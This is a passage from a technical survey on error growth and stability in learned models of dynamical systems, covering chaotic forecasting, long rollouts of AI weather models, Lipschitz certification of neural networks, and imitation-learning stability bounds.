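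*Sensitivity-Constrained Neural Operators for Data-Efficient Forward and Inverse Modeling* (2026) gives some support for using the true system's derivatives. Its one-step models, trained on the first 12.5 seconds of simulated flows and run for 25 seconds, accumulated error more slowly when the training data included the simulator's sensitivities.

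## Forecasting chaotic systems, with weather as the test case

A chaotic system magnifies small errors by itself. Even a perfect model that starts from a slightly wrong measurement eventually loses the true trajectory, and no training can prevent this. A rule for a single number shows how it happens. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and drop the whole part if the result is 1 or more:

$$F(x) = 2x \bmod 1$$

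From 0.2 the rule gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 again. From 0.201 it gives 0.402, 0.804, 0.608 and 0.216. The gap doubles at each step, growing from 0.001 to 0.256 after eight steps, although both sequences stay between 0 and 1.

### Lyapunov exponents and the forecast horizon

The Lyapunov exponent, the average growth rate introduced earlier, can be written as

$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{1}{t}\,\ln\frac{\lVert\delta_t\rVert}{\lVert\delta_0\rVert}$$

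Here $\delta_0$ is a starting difference so small that the Jacobians describe its growth exactly. For the doubling rule, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. A system with several variables has one exponent for each, and almost any small error eventually grows at the rate given by the largest exponent. If that exponent is positive and the states stay within a limited range, the system is chaotic.

The standard example is a three-variable model of heated air that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963:

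$$\dot x = 10(y-x), \qquad \dot y = x(28-z)-y, \qquad \dot z = xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z$$

The Lorenz system's Lyapunov exponents are about 0.9, 0 and −14.6 per unit of time. Errors in one direction therefore grow, while errors in another shrink almost to nothing within one time unit. The strong damping pulls every trajectory onto a thin, butterfly-shaped set of states called the attractor, where nearby trajectories separate at an average rate given by the positive exponent.

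An error that starts at ε and grows at the rate λ reaches a tolerance Δ when $\varepsilon e^{\lambda t} = \Delta$. The forecast horizon is therefore about

$$T \approx \frac{\ln(\Delta/\varepsilon)}{\lambda}$$

With λ = 0.9, a starting error of 0.001 and a tolerance of 10, the horizon is about 10 time units. Halving the starting error adds ln 2/0.9, or about 0.8 time units. Doubling the horizon would require a starting error 10,000 times smaller.

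In a rollout, the model adds new error at every step. Suppose that a model of this system takes steps of 0.01 time units and adds an error of 0.001 each time in the direction that grows. With a gain of $e^{0.009}$ in the error recurrence, the error reaches 10 after about 500 steps, or 5 time units instead of 10. As before, halving the one-step error adds only about 0.8 time units.

### An error bound based on the learned system

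For recurrent networks, Grigoryeva and colleagues prove a bound of this exponential form. In the notation of the section on bounded errors, where ε is the largest prediction error under true inputs, it is

$$\lVert \hat y_t - y_t \rVert \le \varepsilon\left(1 + 2L_hL_y R\,e^{(\lambda+\delta)t}\right)$$

for every step t up to some limit. $L_y$ limits the effect of an input on the network's internal state, and $L_h$ the effect of that state on the prediction. λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent per step of the *learned* closed-loop system, or zero if that exponent is negative. Anyone who has the network can compute it, whereas the exponent of the real system is usually unknown. The small allowance δ covers fluctuations around the average rate. R depends on δ and on the starting state, and the proof shows that it exists without giving its value.

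The bound has a time limit because the proof treats errors as nearly linear, which works only while they are small. The limit is also hard to compute.

Grigoryeva and colleagues tested the growth rate on echo state networks with 1,000 internal units. With all three Lorenz variables as input, the network's exponent was 0.873 per time unit, and the average error over 100 forecasts grew at nearly that rate until it levelled off shortly before nine Lyapunov times. A network that received only the first variable had an exponent of 1.015, and its average error levelled off at around seven Lyapunov times. The tests provide little evidence about the size of the bound, because the researchers set R for each forecast to the smallest value that made the bound hold. For the network with one input variable, R averaged 62 but reached 884.

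Even so, the exponent is far more informative than worst-case gains. In the first network, $L_hL_y$ alone is about 18, so a bound based on these constants would allow error growth of at least 18-fold per step, while the exponent implies average growth of 1.8% per step.

However, a low exponent in the learned system does not guarantee a better forecast. If the real system's exponent is much higher, the network cannot be reproducing the real system's behavior, and the difference has to appear in ε or R.

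### Why a contracting model is the wrong aim

Contraction is the extreme case of this problem. Suppose G receives no outside inputs and shrinks the distance between any two states to at most ρ times its previous value, with ρ below 1. By Banach's theorem, G has a single fixed point $x^*$, and every rollout converges to it. The real system keeps moving, so G must make errors, and we can calculate how large they must be.

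Let r be the distance from $x^*$ to the farthest state on the true attractor. That state follows some other state x on the attractor, so it equals F(x). Since $G(x^*) = x^*$,

$$F(x) - x^* = [F(x) - G(x)] + [G(x) - G(x^*)]$$

The first bracket is a one-step error, of size at most ε. The second has size at most ρr, because x is no farther than r from the fixed point. Therefore r ≤ ε + ρr, or r ≤ ε/(1 − ρ). Two states on the attractor can be at most 2r apart. If the true states span a distance D, the largest one-step error must be at least

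$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{D(1-\rho)}{2}$$

The same limit appears in the section on bounded errors for two trajectories that stay permanently apart, but the version here requires only one trajectory that keeps moving.

If the states span 40 units and ρ is 0.999, which is plausible for a very short time step, the largest one-step error can be as small as 0.02. A contracting model might then pass a one-step test, but its rollout still converges to a single point that is at least 20 units from some true state.

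Known outside inputs can remove this conflict. Let a temperature follow $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + u_t$, where the heating $u_t$ alternates between 15 and 5. Every starting temperature leads to the same alternation between 23.3 and 16.7 °C. The system contracts, and a model with the same formula has no error, even though the two alternating temperatures are 6.7 degrees apart. The proof fails here because there is no fixed point, as the inputs keep moving the state to which all trajectories converge.

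The inputs have to account for the variation, though. The calendar determines how much sunlight reaches each latitude, but not which July days are stormy. A contracting model whose only input is the date eventually produces the same weather every year. The lower bound then applies again, with D as the distance between the true states on the same date in different years.

### Bounded, accurate and realistic forecasts

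Bounded error is a weak requirement, because a forecast that always predicts the long-run average meets it, and so does a model that settles at the wrong temperature. Requiring accuracy at each moment is too strict beyond the forecast horizon.

Past the predictability horizon, ordinary error scores are better for an unrealistic constant forecast than for a realistic rollout. If a quantity has a standard deviation of σ, always predicting its average gives a root-mean-square error of σ. A rollout with perfectly realistic variability but no remaining connection to the truth has a root-mean-square error of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, about 41% more.

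A better aim for long forecasts is to reproduce how often the system visits each kind of state. *Data-Adaptive Learning of Dynamical Systems by Matching Transfer Operators and Invariant Measures* (Huang, Botvinick-Greenhouse and Yang, 2026) describes these frequencies with the invariant measure, a probability distribution that one step of the system leaves unchanged. For the doubling rule, the uniform distribution from 0 to 1 is invariant. For example, the numbers that land between 0.2 and 0.3 come from two intervals, 0.10 to 0.15 and 0.60 to 0.65, whose combined length is also 0.1. For the atmosphere, the corresponding distribution is the climate.

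A system can have several invariant measures. For example, the doubling rule maps 0 to 0, so a distribution with all its probability at 0 is also invariant, but it describes the long-run behavior of hardly any trajectories. The useful invariant measure is the *physical measure*, which gives the correct long-run averages for almost every starting state in some region.

A model can match the distribution of states but still get the movement between them wrong. For example, a rule that leaves every number unchanged preserves the even spread, just as the doubling rule does. Huang and colleagues therefore divide the states into cells and train the model to match the probability of moving from each cell to each other cell. With two cells, the doubling rule sends half the numbers in each cell to the other, while the rule that leaves numbers unchanged sends none. The cells must be fairly small, because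 with only two, a coin toss would also match the doubling rule's probabilities.

This method needs only recorded trajectories. With hard cell borders, a small change in a prediction would usually leave it in the same cell, so training uses smooth weights instead, which allow the model to be adjusted gradually. In tests on two Lorenz systems and on sea-surface temperatures, the method gave more reliable long-run behavior than matching trajectories point by point, especially with noisy or widely spaced data.

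### Shadowing

A rollout can be wrong about the trajectory it was meant to follow and still stay close to another true trajectory. Suppose that a model of the doubling rule always adds 0.001:

$$G(x) = (2x + 0.001) \bmod 1$$

Starting at 0.2, the model predicts 0.401, 0.803, 0.607 and 0.215. The true trajectory from 0.2 soon moves far from this rollout, but the true trajectory from 0.201 runs 0.402, 0.804, 0.608 and 0.216, and stays exactly 0.001 from the rollout forever. The rollout is a nearly perfect forecast for a slightly different starting point, a property mathematicians call *shadowing*.

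In an expanding direction, a small change at the start can also cancel errors that vary from step to step, even those made many steps later, because the system enlarges the change over time. For the doubling rule, an error at the first step needs a starting correction half its size, an error at the second step needs a quarter, and so on, so the total correction is never larger than the largest one-step error. In a contracting direction, errors fade and need no correction.

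*When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* (Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy, 2024) uses shadowing to explain when a learned model has the right long-run statistics. The theorem covers uniformly hyperbolic systems, in which every small error splits into a part that grows and a part that shrinks, both at guaranteed rates. If the model's predictions and Jacobians are close to those of the true map, including at the states its own rollouts visit, then each rollout has a true trajectory near it. If that trajectory is typical of the system, the rollout's long-run averages are nearly correct.

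Most starting points of the doubling rule are typical and lead to numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the ones a computer can store are not. A computer stores 0.1 as a binary fraction with a finite number of digits, and each doubling removes one, so the computed value reaches exactly 0 within 60 steps and stays there. The computed sequence is a true trajectory from the stored number, yet its long-run average is 0 instead of 0.5.

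### Matching the true Jacobians

The theorem suggests training on the Jacobian as well as the next state, with a loss such as

$$\lVert G(x)-F(x)\rVert^2 + w\,\lVert J_G(x)-J_F(x)\rVert^2$$

where w sets the weight of the second term. Park and colleagues compared models of the Lorenz system trained with and without this term on 10,000 states. The networks learn the rate of change, and a numerical integrator advances the state by 0.01 time units. The first results column below is the Wasserstein distance between the true and learned long-run distributions, and the second is the combined error in the three Lyapunov exponents.

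| Network | Jacobian matching | Distance between distributions | Error in exponents | Error in long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | No | 19.0 | 9.7 | 15.2 |
| Fully connected | Yes | 0.68 | 0.012 | 0.65 |
| ResNet | No | 1.36 | 10.9 | 0.78 |
| ResNet | Yes | 0.14 | 0.011 | 0.06 |
| FNO | No | 10.5 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| FNO | Yes | 1.31 | 0.051 | 0.97 |

The fully connected network without Jacobian matching had an average error below 5% in the rates of change and got the positive exponent about right. Its largest mistake was in the strongly negative exponent, which describes how the system returns to its attractor. True states hardly vary across a thin attractor, so the data leave the response to differences in that direction undetermined, much as they did with the two thermometers in the previous section. But that cannot be the whole explanation, since adding training states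 from outside the attractor did not correct the statistics.

On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the best model with Jacobian matching estimated more than half of the first 64 Lyapunov exponents to within 10%, while the best model without it managed two. Most of the test systems, including Lorenz's, are not uniformly hyperbolic, so the theorem does not cover them and the evidence for them is only experimental.

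Jacobian matching fixes the slope of the model at the training states, but not how the slope changes between them. Kang, Nguyen and Bui-Thanh (2026), in *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching*, therefore compare the Jacobians at randomly shifted states. In one dimension, let the slopes of the model and the truth differ by a at a training state, and let this difference change by b per unit. At a state shifted by ξ the difference is about a + bξ. If ξ has mean 0 and standard deviation η, the average square is

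$$a^2 + \eta^2 b^2$$

The loss thus penalises errors in curvature without computing second derivatives. The full theorem has further terms, which are small when the shifts are small and the slopes already match well.

The next table gives results on the Lorenz system for models trained on one-step and two-step trajectories. "Exponent" is the error in the largest Lyapunov exponent, whose true value was 0.904.

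| What training matches | One step: distance | One step: exponent | Two steps: distance | Two steps: exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories only | Left the attractor | – | Left the attractor | – |
| Trajectories, also from shifted states | 1.05 | 0.045 | 0.92 | 0.011 |
| Trajectories and Jacobians | 1.20 | 0.009 | 0.99 | 0.002 |
| The same, plus second derivatives | 1.00 | 0.003 | 1.04 | 0.005 |
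| Trajectories and Jacobians, also from shifted states | 0.93 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.005 |

With one-step training, the randomised method was best on both measures, but with two-step training, plain Jacobian matching was as good or better. The stronger argument for the randomised method is its reliability: across five training runs per method, it was the only one that never produced a rollout with wildly wrong exponents in 5,000 attempts. Direct matching of second derivatives produced such rollouts in four of its five runs.

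Kang and colleagues also tested a Lorenz 96 system with 396 variables, in which the network replaced only one term of the equations for the 36 slow variables. As the external forcing increased beyond its training value, models that matched only first derivatives moved into a false state with very large swings. Models that also matched curvature continued to produce accurate distributions.

Both studies need a simulator that can supply the true Jacobian, which takes a lot of computation for a system with many variables. If the simulator doesn't provide derivatives, a builder can still restart it from shifted states, as in the second row of the table. In that comparison, the model stayed on the attractor without Jacobians, but its largest exponent was still off by about 5% after one-step training. If only a historical record is available, neither approach works, which leaves a method like that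 of Huang and colleagues.

Models can also fail when shadowing trajectories are atypical. Park and colleagues tested a known case, a "plucked" version of the tent map, which is a simple rule similar to doubling. The trained model closely matched both the map and its derivative, but its long-run statistics and Lyapunov exponent were wrong. Small training errors can cause this when tiny changes to a system can greatly alter its long-run statistics.

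### Two years of AI weather

Weather models are a harder test because nobody can compute the true Jacobian of the atmosphere. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine of them forward two years from 1 January 2021, in 2,920 six-hour steps. Most were designed for forecasts of up to about 15 days. The researchers compared the results with ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which all nine models had been trained on.

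The paper distinguishes three failures. In a *blow-up*, the highest or lowest value on the globe grows exponentially. In a *drift*, the forecast moves gradually away from realistic values. In a *loss of seasonality*, the large-scale pattern stays far outside its normal range for the time of year for at least 45 days. The table gives the day blow-up and loss of seasonality began for air temperature near the ground.

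| Model | Blow-up | Loss of seasonality |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (Microsoft) | None | None |
| SFNO (Nvidia) | None | None |
| DLESyM (University of Washington) | None | None |
| Pangu-Weather (Huawei) | None | Day 181 |
| FuXi (Fudan University) | Day 431 | Day 185 |
| GraphCast (Google DeepMind) | Day 360 | Day 228 |
| GenCast (Google DeepMind) | Day 76 | Day 96 |
| AIFS (ECMWF) | Day 41 | Day 599 |
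| FourCastNet (Nvidia) | Day 8 | Day 60 |

A forecast can stay bounded and still fail, as Pangu-Weather's did when it settled into a state without seasons. In AIFS, the large-scale pattern followed the seasons for more than a year and a half, but temperatures blew up in limited areas. Six of the nine AIFS variables that the study examined never blew up.

To find out why some models stayed stable, Lehmann and colleagues added random noise as large as each variable's standard deviation to the starting weather. In GraphCast, the difference between the noisy and noise-free rollouts soon grew exponentially. Aurora and SFNO turned the noisy input back into realistic weather. In these models, the difference fell at first, then rose again within ten days as the two rollouts developed different weather.

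A good model of a chaotic system should behave roughly as the Lorenz system does, damping errors that lead away from the attractor and letting differences along the attractor grow. If the model contracted in every direction, those differences would shrink instead.

Lehmann and colleagues started Aurora and SFNO from five fields of pure noise. At the surface, the rollouts differed about as much as real weather does, but higher up they differed only about a third as much. Neither model appeared to be repeating weather from its training data.

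The seasons in Aurora and AIFS came from the date, which both models receive as an input. When the researchers gave them January weather with a June date, both changed to June weather within days. Holding the date constant removed the seasonal cycle. A small version of Aurora trained without dates remained stable but had no seasons, and Pangu-Weather, which also receives no date, lost its seasons too. A correct seasonal cycle is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the slow behavior of the atmosphere.

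### Spectral bias as an early explanation

Three years earlier, Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh (2023), in *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models*, had proposed that all such failures come from *spectral bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn large patterns first and small ones poorly. In a turbulent flow, large and small patterns affect each other, so errors in the small ones spread to the large ones during a rollout.

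For a simple network with one layer, the training signal for a pattern with k waves across the domain is proportional to the remaining error in that pattern times

$$e^{-\pi k/(2|w|)}$$

where w is a weight in the network. With w = 1, this factor is about 0.2 for k = 1 and less than a millionth for k = 10. Small patterns also carry little energy to begin with, so training almost stops correcting them.

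The paper also warned against judging a long forecast by whether individual weather maps look plausible. Pangu-Weather with a 24-hour step stayed bounded for ten years, but its average high-altitude winds near the equator were far too strong.

The two-year rollouts support part of this account. In GraphCast and AIFS, instability began with too much energy in small patterns, which then spread to larger ones. The evidence for a universal cause is weaker. Aurora and SFNO had too little small-scale energy in most variables but remained stable. Most of their blur was already present after one step, and the rollout added little. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also noted that GraphCast's instability might have another cause. Poor small-scale detail is therefore a defect, but a model with it can still run for years. Stability depends more on whether the model damps or amplifies small-scale errors.

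### The missing butterfly effect

The forecast horizon formula assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate, so each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by the same amount of time. In the atmosphere, small patterns change faster than large ones, so very small errors grow fastest. If an error takes a day to spread from medium-sized weather systems to ones twice as large, and half as long at each smaller scale, the total time from even the smallest scale is less than 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or two days. Better measurements therefore eventually add almost no time to the forecast. Meteorologists call this limit the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos.

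In August 2026, Hassanzadeh and colleagues reported that AI weather models do not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. They changed the starting weather slightly and measured how quickly the winds in the resulting forecasts diverged. In ICON, a conventional physics-based model, the smallest changes grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the AI models, small and large changes grew at the same, much slower rate. The AI models are still chaotic, but their error growth resembles that of the three-variable Lorenz system, which has no small scales.

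AI weather models may fail to show the butterfly effect because of their training data. Weather archives leave out small patterns, fast changes and some variables altogether. This explanation was tested on a version of Lorenz 96 with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at long time steps, reproduced the behavior of the AI weather models. Networks with the same design and loss, trained on all the variables at the shortest step, showed fast error growth similar to the butterfly effect. Their forecasts of the slow variables were also about seven times less accurate than those of the first networks.

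The first group forecast better even though its largest Lyapunov exponent was about eight times too small. This is possible because the exponent describes only extremely small errors. If errors grow at a rate of 8 until they reach 0.01, where the fast variables can diverge no further, and at a rate of 1 after that, an error of 0.000001 takes about 8 time units to reach 10. The horizon formula with λ = 8 gives only 2. A model that learns the average effect of the fast variables, without simulating them, can avoid the fast early growth.

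Hassanzadeh and colleagues found more evidence by training models to run backwards. Reversing time turns strong damping into strong growth. In the three-variable Lorenz system run backwards, an error would grow about two million-fold in one time unit, so a backward forecast should fail almost at once. Yet a backward network trained on ERA5 predicted past weather with useful accuracy for 6.5 days, against 9.1 days for the forward version. The system it learned must have much weaker damping than the real atmosphere.

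Pangu-Weather comes in versions with four different time steps, so the effect of step length could be tested on a full weather model. With a 24-hour step, small changes grew slowly and forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days. With a one-hour step, small changes grew much faster, more as they do in ICON, but forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days.

This comparison is less conclusive than the one on Lorenz 96. The one-hour model makes 24 times as many predictions per day, so it has more chances to add errors of its own. It also produced more variation in the smallest patterns than ERA5 contains, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues had already seen it blow up in long runs. In Lorenz 96, a shorter step did not restore the fast error growth when the fast variables were missing. Some of the growth in the one-hour model may therefore be excess amplification by the model that resembles the butterfly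 effect.

Slow error growth can be seen as an advantage, because a model that captures the average influence of small patterns without their fast-growing errors is more useful for forecasting next week's large-scale weather. Many conventional forecasting models similarly leave out sound waves, which take a lot of computation and hardly affect the weather.

The lack of a butterfly effect can also be read as a defect, because small patterns, unlike sound waves, affect the weather. Forecasters estimate uncertainty by running a model from many slightly different starting states, and if the differences grow too slowly, the forecast can look more certain than it is. Researchers also cannot use a model without the butterfly effect to find out how far ahead the real atmosphere is predictable. Hassanzadeh and colleagues accept both readings. They expect the missing physics to matter most in simulations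 of the climate over many years, where a good score for the first ten days is only weak evidence of accuracy.

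## Proving a bound for a neural network

A proof has to cover every state the rollout could reach, not only the states where someone has measured the trained model. It requires an upper limit on the gain throughout some region, a guarantee that the rollout and the true trajectory stay in that region, and a limit on the one-step error there.

### An upper limit on the gain

The simplest upper limit on a network's gain is the product of its layers' spectral norms. An activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never increases the distance between two inputs. A layer can therefore stretch the difference between two inputs by at most the spectral norm of its weight matrix, and ten layers with a norm of 1.1 have a combined gain of at most $1.1^{10}$, about 2.6.

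This limit can be far too high, because it assumes that the differences leaving each layer lie in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose the odd layers multiply the first of two numbers by 1.1 and the second by 0.5, and the even layers do the reverse. Every layer has a norm of 1.1, but each pair of layers multiplies both numbers by 0.55, so the true gain of all ten layers is about 0.05.

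A tighter method, which Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, keeps track of how the layers fit together. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes it as a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem over matrices that standard software can solve. If two inputs to a ReLU neuron differ by Δz, its outputs differ by some Δh between 0 and Δz, so

$$\Delta h\,(\Delta z - \Delta h) \ge 0$$

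The method multiplies each neuron's inequality by a nonnegative weight and adds the results. If the total implies that the squared difference between two outputs of the network is at most t times the squared difference between the corresponding inputs, then $\sqrt{t}$ is an upper bound on the gain. The program searches for the weights that give the smallest t. For the alternating layers above, it finds the true gain.

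Even this method can overestimate the gain, because it constrains each neuron separately. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) returns x, so its gain is 1. Only one of its two neurons is active at a time, but the separate inequalities allow both to be active at once, which gives a bound of 2.

An exact calculation would have to work out which combinations of active neurons are possible, and $n$ neurons have up to $2^n$. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the exact gain is NP-hard, even for two-layer networks, so no known method is fast for every network. Upper limits are easier to tighten in a small region. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes strict upper limits that approach the norm of the exact Jacobian as the region shrinks. In the two-neuron example, the second neuron is never active for inputs between 1 and 2, so the upper limit in that region can be 1.

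### What current methods can certify

In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (September 2026) certified networks with up to 5,000 layers of 50 neurons each. Each network was in a feedback loop with a linear system and a component known only within limits. A one-step model that adds a network's output to a linear update has the same form.

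The certificate bounds the difference between the outputs of two runs of the loop that start from the same state but receive different disturbances. The bound is a fixed multiple of the difference between the disturbances, where each difference is measured as the square root of the sum of squares over all steps. The table shows the smallest multiple each method could certify for a system with five state variables. The small-gain method replaces the whole network with a single limit on its gain.

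| Layers | Full semidefinite program | Wang and colleagues' method | Small-gain method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.76 | 7.91 | 9.82 |
| 60 | 7.68 | 7.75 | 9.20 |
| 100 | Out of memory | 7.98 | 9.72 |
| 5,000 | Out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |

The full program ran out of memory at 80 layers on a laptop with 16 GB. The new method avoids this because the size of its final matrix condition depends only on the widths of the last two layers. In a spacecraft docking example with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the three methods gave 1.15, 1.23 and 1.79. If the new method finds no certificate, it returns "unknown", which does not mean the loop is unstable.

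These networks are deep, but the systems around them are small and mostly linear. Fully nonlinear systems usually need a contraction metric that varies with the state, which is harder to find and check. Tsukamoto and colleagues note that, for systems described by polynomials, one established method of searching for such a metric produces problems whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables.

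In *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025), Li, Zhong and colleagues train a second neural network to produce the metric. During training, a search that takes little compute looks for pairs of nearby states that fail to move closer together, and training continues on those pairs. The verifier α,β-CROWN then checks the finished metric by computing a guaranteed lower bound on the safety margin over a box of states, splitting the box into smaller ones wherever the bound is too weak. The check compares pairs of states, so it doesn't need a Jacobian, which is undefined at some points for a ReLU network. A tutorial for the verifier, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), includes the same check.

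Li and colleagues verified four systems, each with only two state variables. Verification took between one and five minutes for three of them, and 5.8 hours for a pendulum with a neural controller. The learned metrics proved contraction in 89–100% of the region where the system was already known to settle. A constant metric proved it in 14–34% of that region for the first three systems and gave no useful region for the pendulum. The oil reservoir model of Etienam and colleagues has 453,376 state variables, so no such proof can be expected soon for a model of that size.

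For larger models, a builder can estimate the gain by computing the Jacobian's norm at many sampled states. The largest value found is a lower bound on the true maximum, so it can disprove contraction in a given norm but cannot prove it. Suppose a state has 20 components and the gain is dangerous only when every component is in the upper half of its range. This region fills about a millionth of the space, so 10,000 random samples would miss it 99% of the time. A gradient search for the worst state is more effective than random sampling, but it can also miss it.

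### Keeping the rollout in the region

A region is *invariant* if the model maps every state in it to another state in it, so a rollout that starts there stays there. If the region is also convex and contains the true trajectory, and the model's gain is at most ρ throughout the region, then the error recurrence holds at every step of that rollout. The tube from the section on bounded errors does not have to fit inside the region.

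This covers a case that the tube theorem does not. With the true map $F(x) = x^2$, a true state of 0 and the model $G(x) = x^2 + \varepsilon$, the tube does not fit in any region once ε exceeds 0.125. For ε = 0.2, however, G maps the interval from 0 to 0.28 into the interval from 0.2 to 0.2784, so the rollout stays below 0.28. It converges to about 0.276.

To find an invariant region, Li and colleagues look for a function V of the state that falls by at least a fixed fraction at every step. The states where V is below some threshold then form an invariant region, as long as no step leaves the box that the verifier checks. This works for systems that settle at a resting state, as all four of their systems do.

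A builder can also make a box invariant by replacing every prediction outside it with the nearest point inside, as measured by Euclidean distance. This never moves two predictions further apart, and it never increases the one-step error if the true states always lie in the box. However, the limit on the gain must then hold throughout the box, which is usually much larger than the tube.

Calculations on the model alone cannot show that the *true* trajectory stays in the region. Physical limits guarantee this for some quantities, such as the share of water in a reservoir cell, which is always between 0 and 1. For other quantities, the proof has to assume that future values will stay within the range of past records.

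### Average and worst-case error

If the model contracts everywhere, the average one-step error on held-out data is enough. Let $d_t$ be the one-step error at the true state on step t. Applying the error recurrence repeatedly gives

$$e_T \le \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \rho^{\,T-1-t}\,\lVert d_t \rVert$$

Averaging both sides over many forecasts replaces the largest error in the earlier limit with the average error. If the average size of $d_t$ is at most $\bar\varepsilon$ at every step, the average rollout error is at most $\bar\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$. The held-out data only have to come from the same conditions as the forecasts.

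If the model contracts only in a region, a small average one-step error does not guarantee a bounded rollout error. Suppose each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding an error of 10 and otherwise adds none, so the average one-step error is 0.01. If every error halves at each step, the average rollout error stays below 0.02. But if only errors below 1 halve and larger ones double, the first error of 10 keeps doubling. Such an error occurs within 1,000 steps in 63% of rollouts.

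Proving an error bound for a neural network requires a limit on its largest one-step error along the true trajectory. Held-out data cannot provide that limit without an assumption about how fast the error can change between tested states. Even then, a grid with ten points for each of six variables has a million states to test.

Held-out data can support a weaker guarantee for a fixed number of steps. If one true state in 10,000 has an error too large for the tube theorem, a 100-step forecast avoids all such states with at least 99% probability. For 5,000 steps, the guaranteed probability is only 50%.

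### Why a stable system can have an unstable learned loop

In the cases so far, the loop contains only the learned model. In robotics, a learned *policy*, a rule that chooses an action from the current state, often acts on a real system that nobody has modelled exactly. If the real system is stable, and the expert who demonstrated the task kept it stable, one might hope that an accurate copy of the expert will also keep it stable.

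Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that this can fail. The learner receives n recordings of the expert's states and actions, does not know the system's equations, and cannot experiment. The system contracts after a possible initial rise, both on its own and under the expert's control, and all the functions involved are smooth. Even so, for some families of such problems, a learner can achieve a small average error on the expert's states, yet for any learning method that returns a smooth policy, the error in use is on some member of the family at least a constant times

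$$1.05^H \varepsilon_n$$

after H steps, up to a fixed ceiling. Here $\varepsilon_n$ is the achievable error on the expert's states, which shrinks as n grows. The growth factor is 132 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. Reducing the training error tenfold delays the same failure by only 47 steps.

The proof rests on two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. With one choice of the paper's constants, and with actions u and v, they are

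$$\text{System 1:}\quad p' = 1.4p + 0.6q + u, \qquad q' = -0.6p + 0.2q + v$$

$$\text{System 2:}\quad p' = -0.9p + 0.6q + u, \qquad q' = 0.2q + v$$

Without any actions, both systems settle at zero, with spectral radii of 0.8 and 0.9. The expert for system 1 sets $u = -1.4p - 0.6q$ and $v = 0.6p$, and the expert for system 2 sets $u = 0.9p - 0.6q$ and $v = 0$. Both experts give $p' = 0$ and $q' = 0.2q$.

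If every demonstration starts with p = 0, p stays at zero and both experts choose $u = -0.6q$ and $v = 0$. The learner therefore cannot tell from the recordings which system it has. A learner that copies the expert must choose $u = ap - 0.6q$ for some number a. Any error in p is then multiplied at each step by 1.4 + a in system 1 and by −0.9 + a in system 2. These factors are always 2.3 apart, so at least one has an absolute value of 1.15 or more. Even with the best compromise, a = −0.25, errors grow about a thousandfold in 50 steps. Doing nothing would be stable in both systems, but it would not match the expert's actions.

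The full proof adds a region of the state space where the expert follows a function too complicated to determine exactly from n examples. The learner's mistake there produces the first error in p. As with the two thermometers in the section on training, the data never vary in the direction in which errors grow.

The authors also tested learning methods on a simulated system of this kind. With more training, a plain copy of the expert made smaller errors on held-out demonstrations but larger errors in use. Random actions were worse at first, but their errors did not accumulate.

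The lower bound has several exceptions:

- If the learner knows the system's equations, it can consider only policies that keep the system stable.
- If the expert's states are spread out enough in every direction, copying works, and the limit on the error grows only in proportion to the number of steps.
- Some unusual policies escape this particular construction. Suppose that the learner knows an error is multiplied by either 2 or −2 but not which. Alternating between the two possible corrections removes the error within two steps. A policy that picks one of them at random each time also succeeds eventually, although the error can first grow large.

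Random, abrupt or history-dependent policies no longer help in some systems that are unstable without control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for some families of these systems with enough state variables, error grows exponentially under every method that learns only from the expert's recordings, even one that produces such a policy.

### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyse two common robotics practices that can restore a guarantee.

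In *action chunking*, the policy chooses several actions from one observation, and the robot carries them all out before observing again. This helps if the system contracts on its own. Suppose a system keeps 0.9 of any error per step, and a learned policy wrongly adds another 0.3 of it. If the policy reacts at every step, the error grows by 20% a step. If the policy instead plans ten actions at a time and predicts that the first will remove the error, the other nine contain no correction. Over the ten steps, the error is then multiplied by $1.2 \times 0.9^9$, or about 0.46.

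If the chunks are long enough, the theorem bounds the squared error in use by a constant times the squared error on the demonstrations, however long the task. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the system's stability constants. The learned policy must also be stable in some model of the system, though that model may be quite wrong. Predicting ten actions but carrying out only the first does not help.

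Noisy demonstrations can help when the system is unstable on its own but stable under the expert's control. Random noise disturbs the robot's actions during the demonstration, but the recording keeps the actions the expert intended. In the example with two systems, the noise would push p away from zero, and the expert's response would reveal which of the two systems is being controlled.

Errors in a policy affect the state only through its actions, so noise added to the actions moves the state most in the directions where such errors grow fastest. The noise therefore need not cover every direction equally. If half of the demonstrations are noisy and the expert and the system are smooth, the squared error when the policy runs is at most proportional to the number of steps times the squared error on the demonstrations. The clean half matters because noise also shifts the average path away from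 the one the robot should follow.

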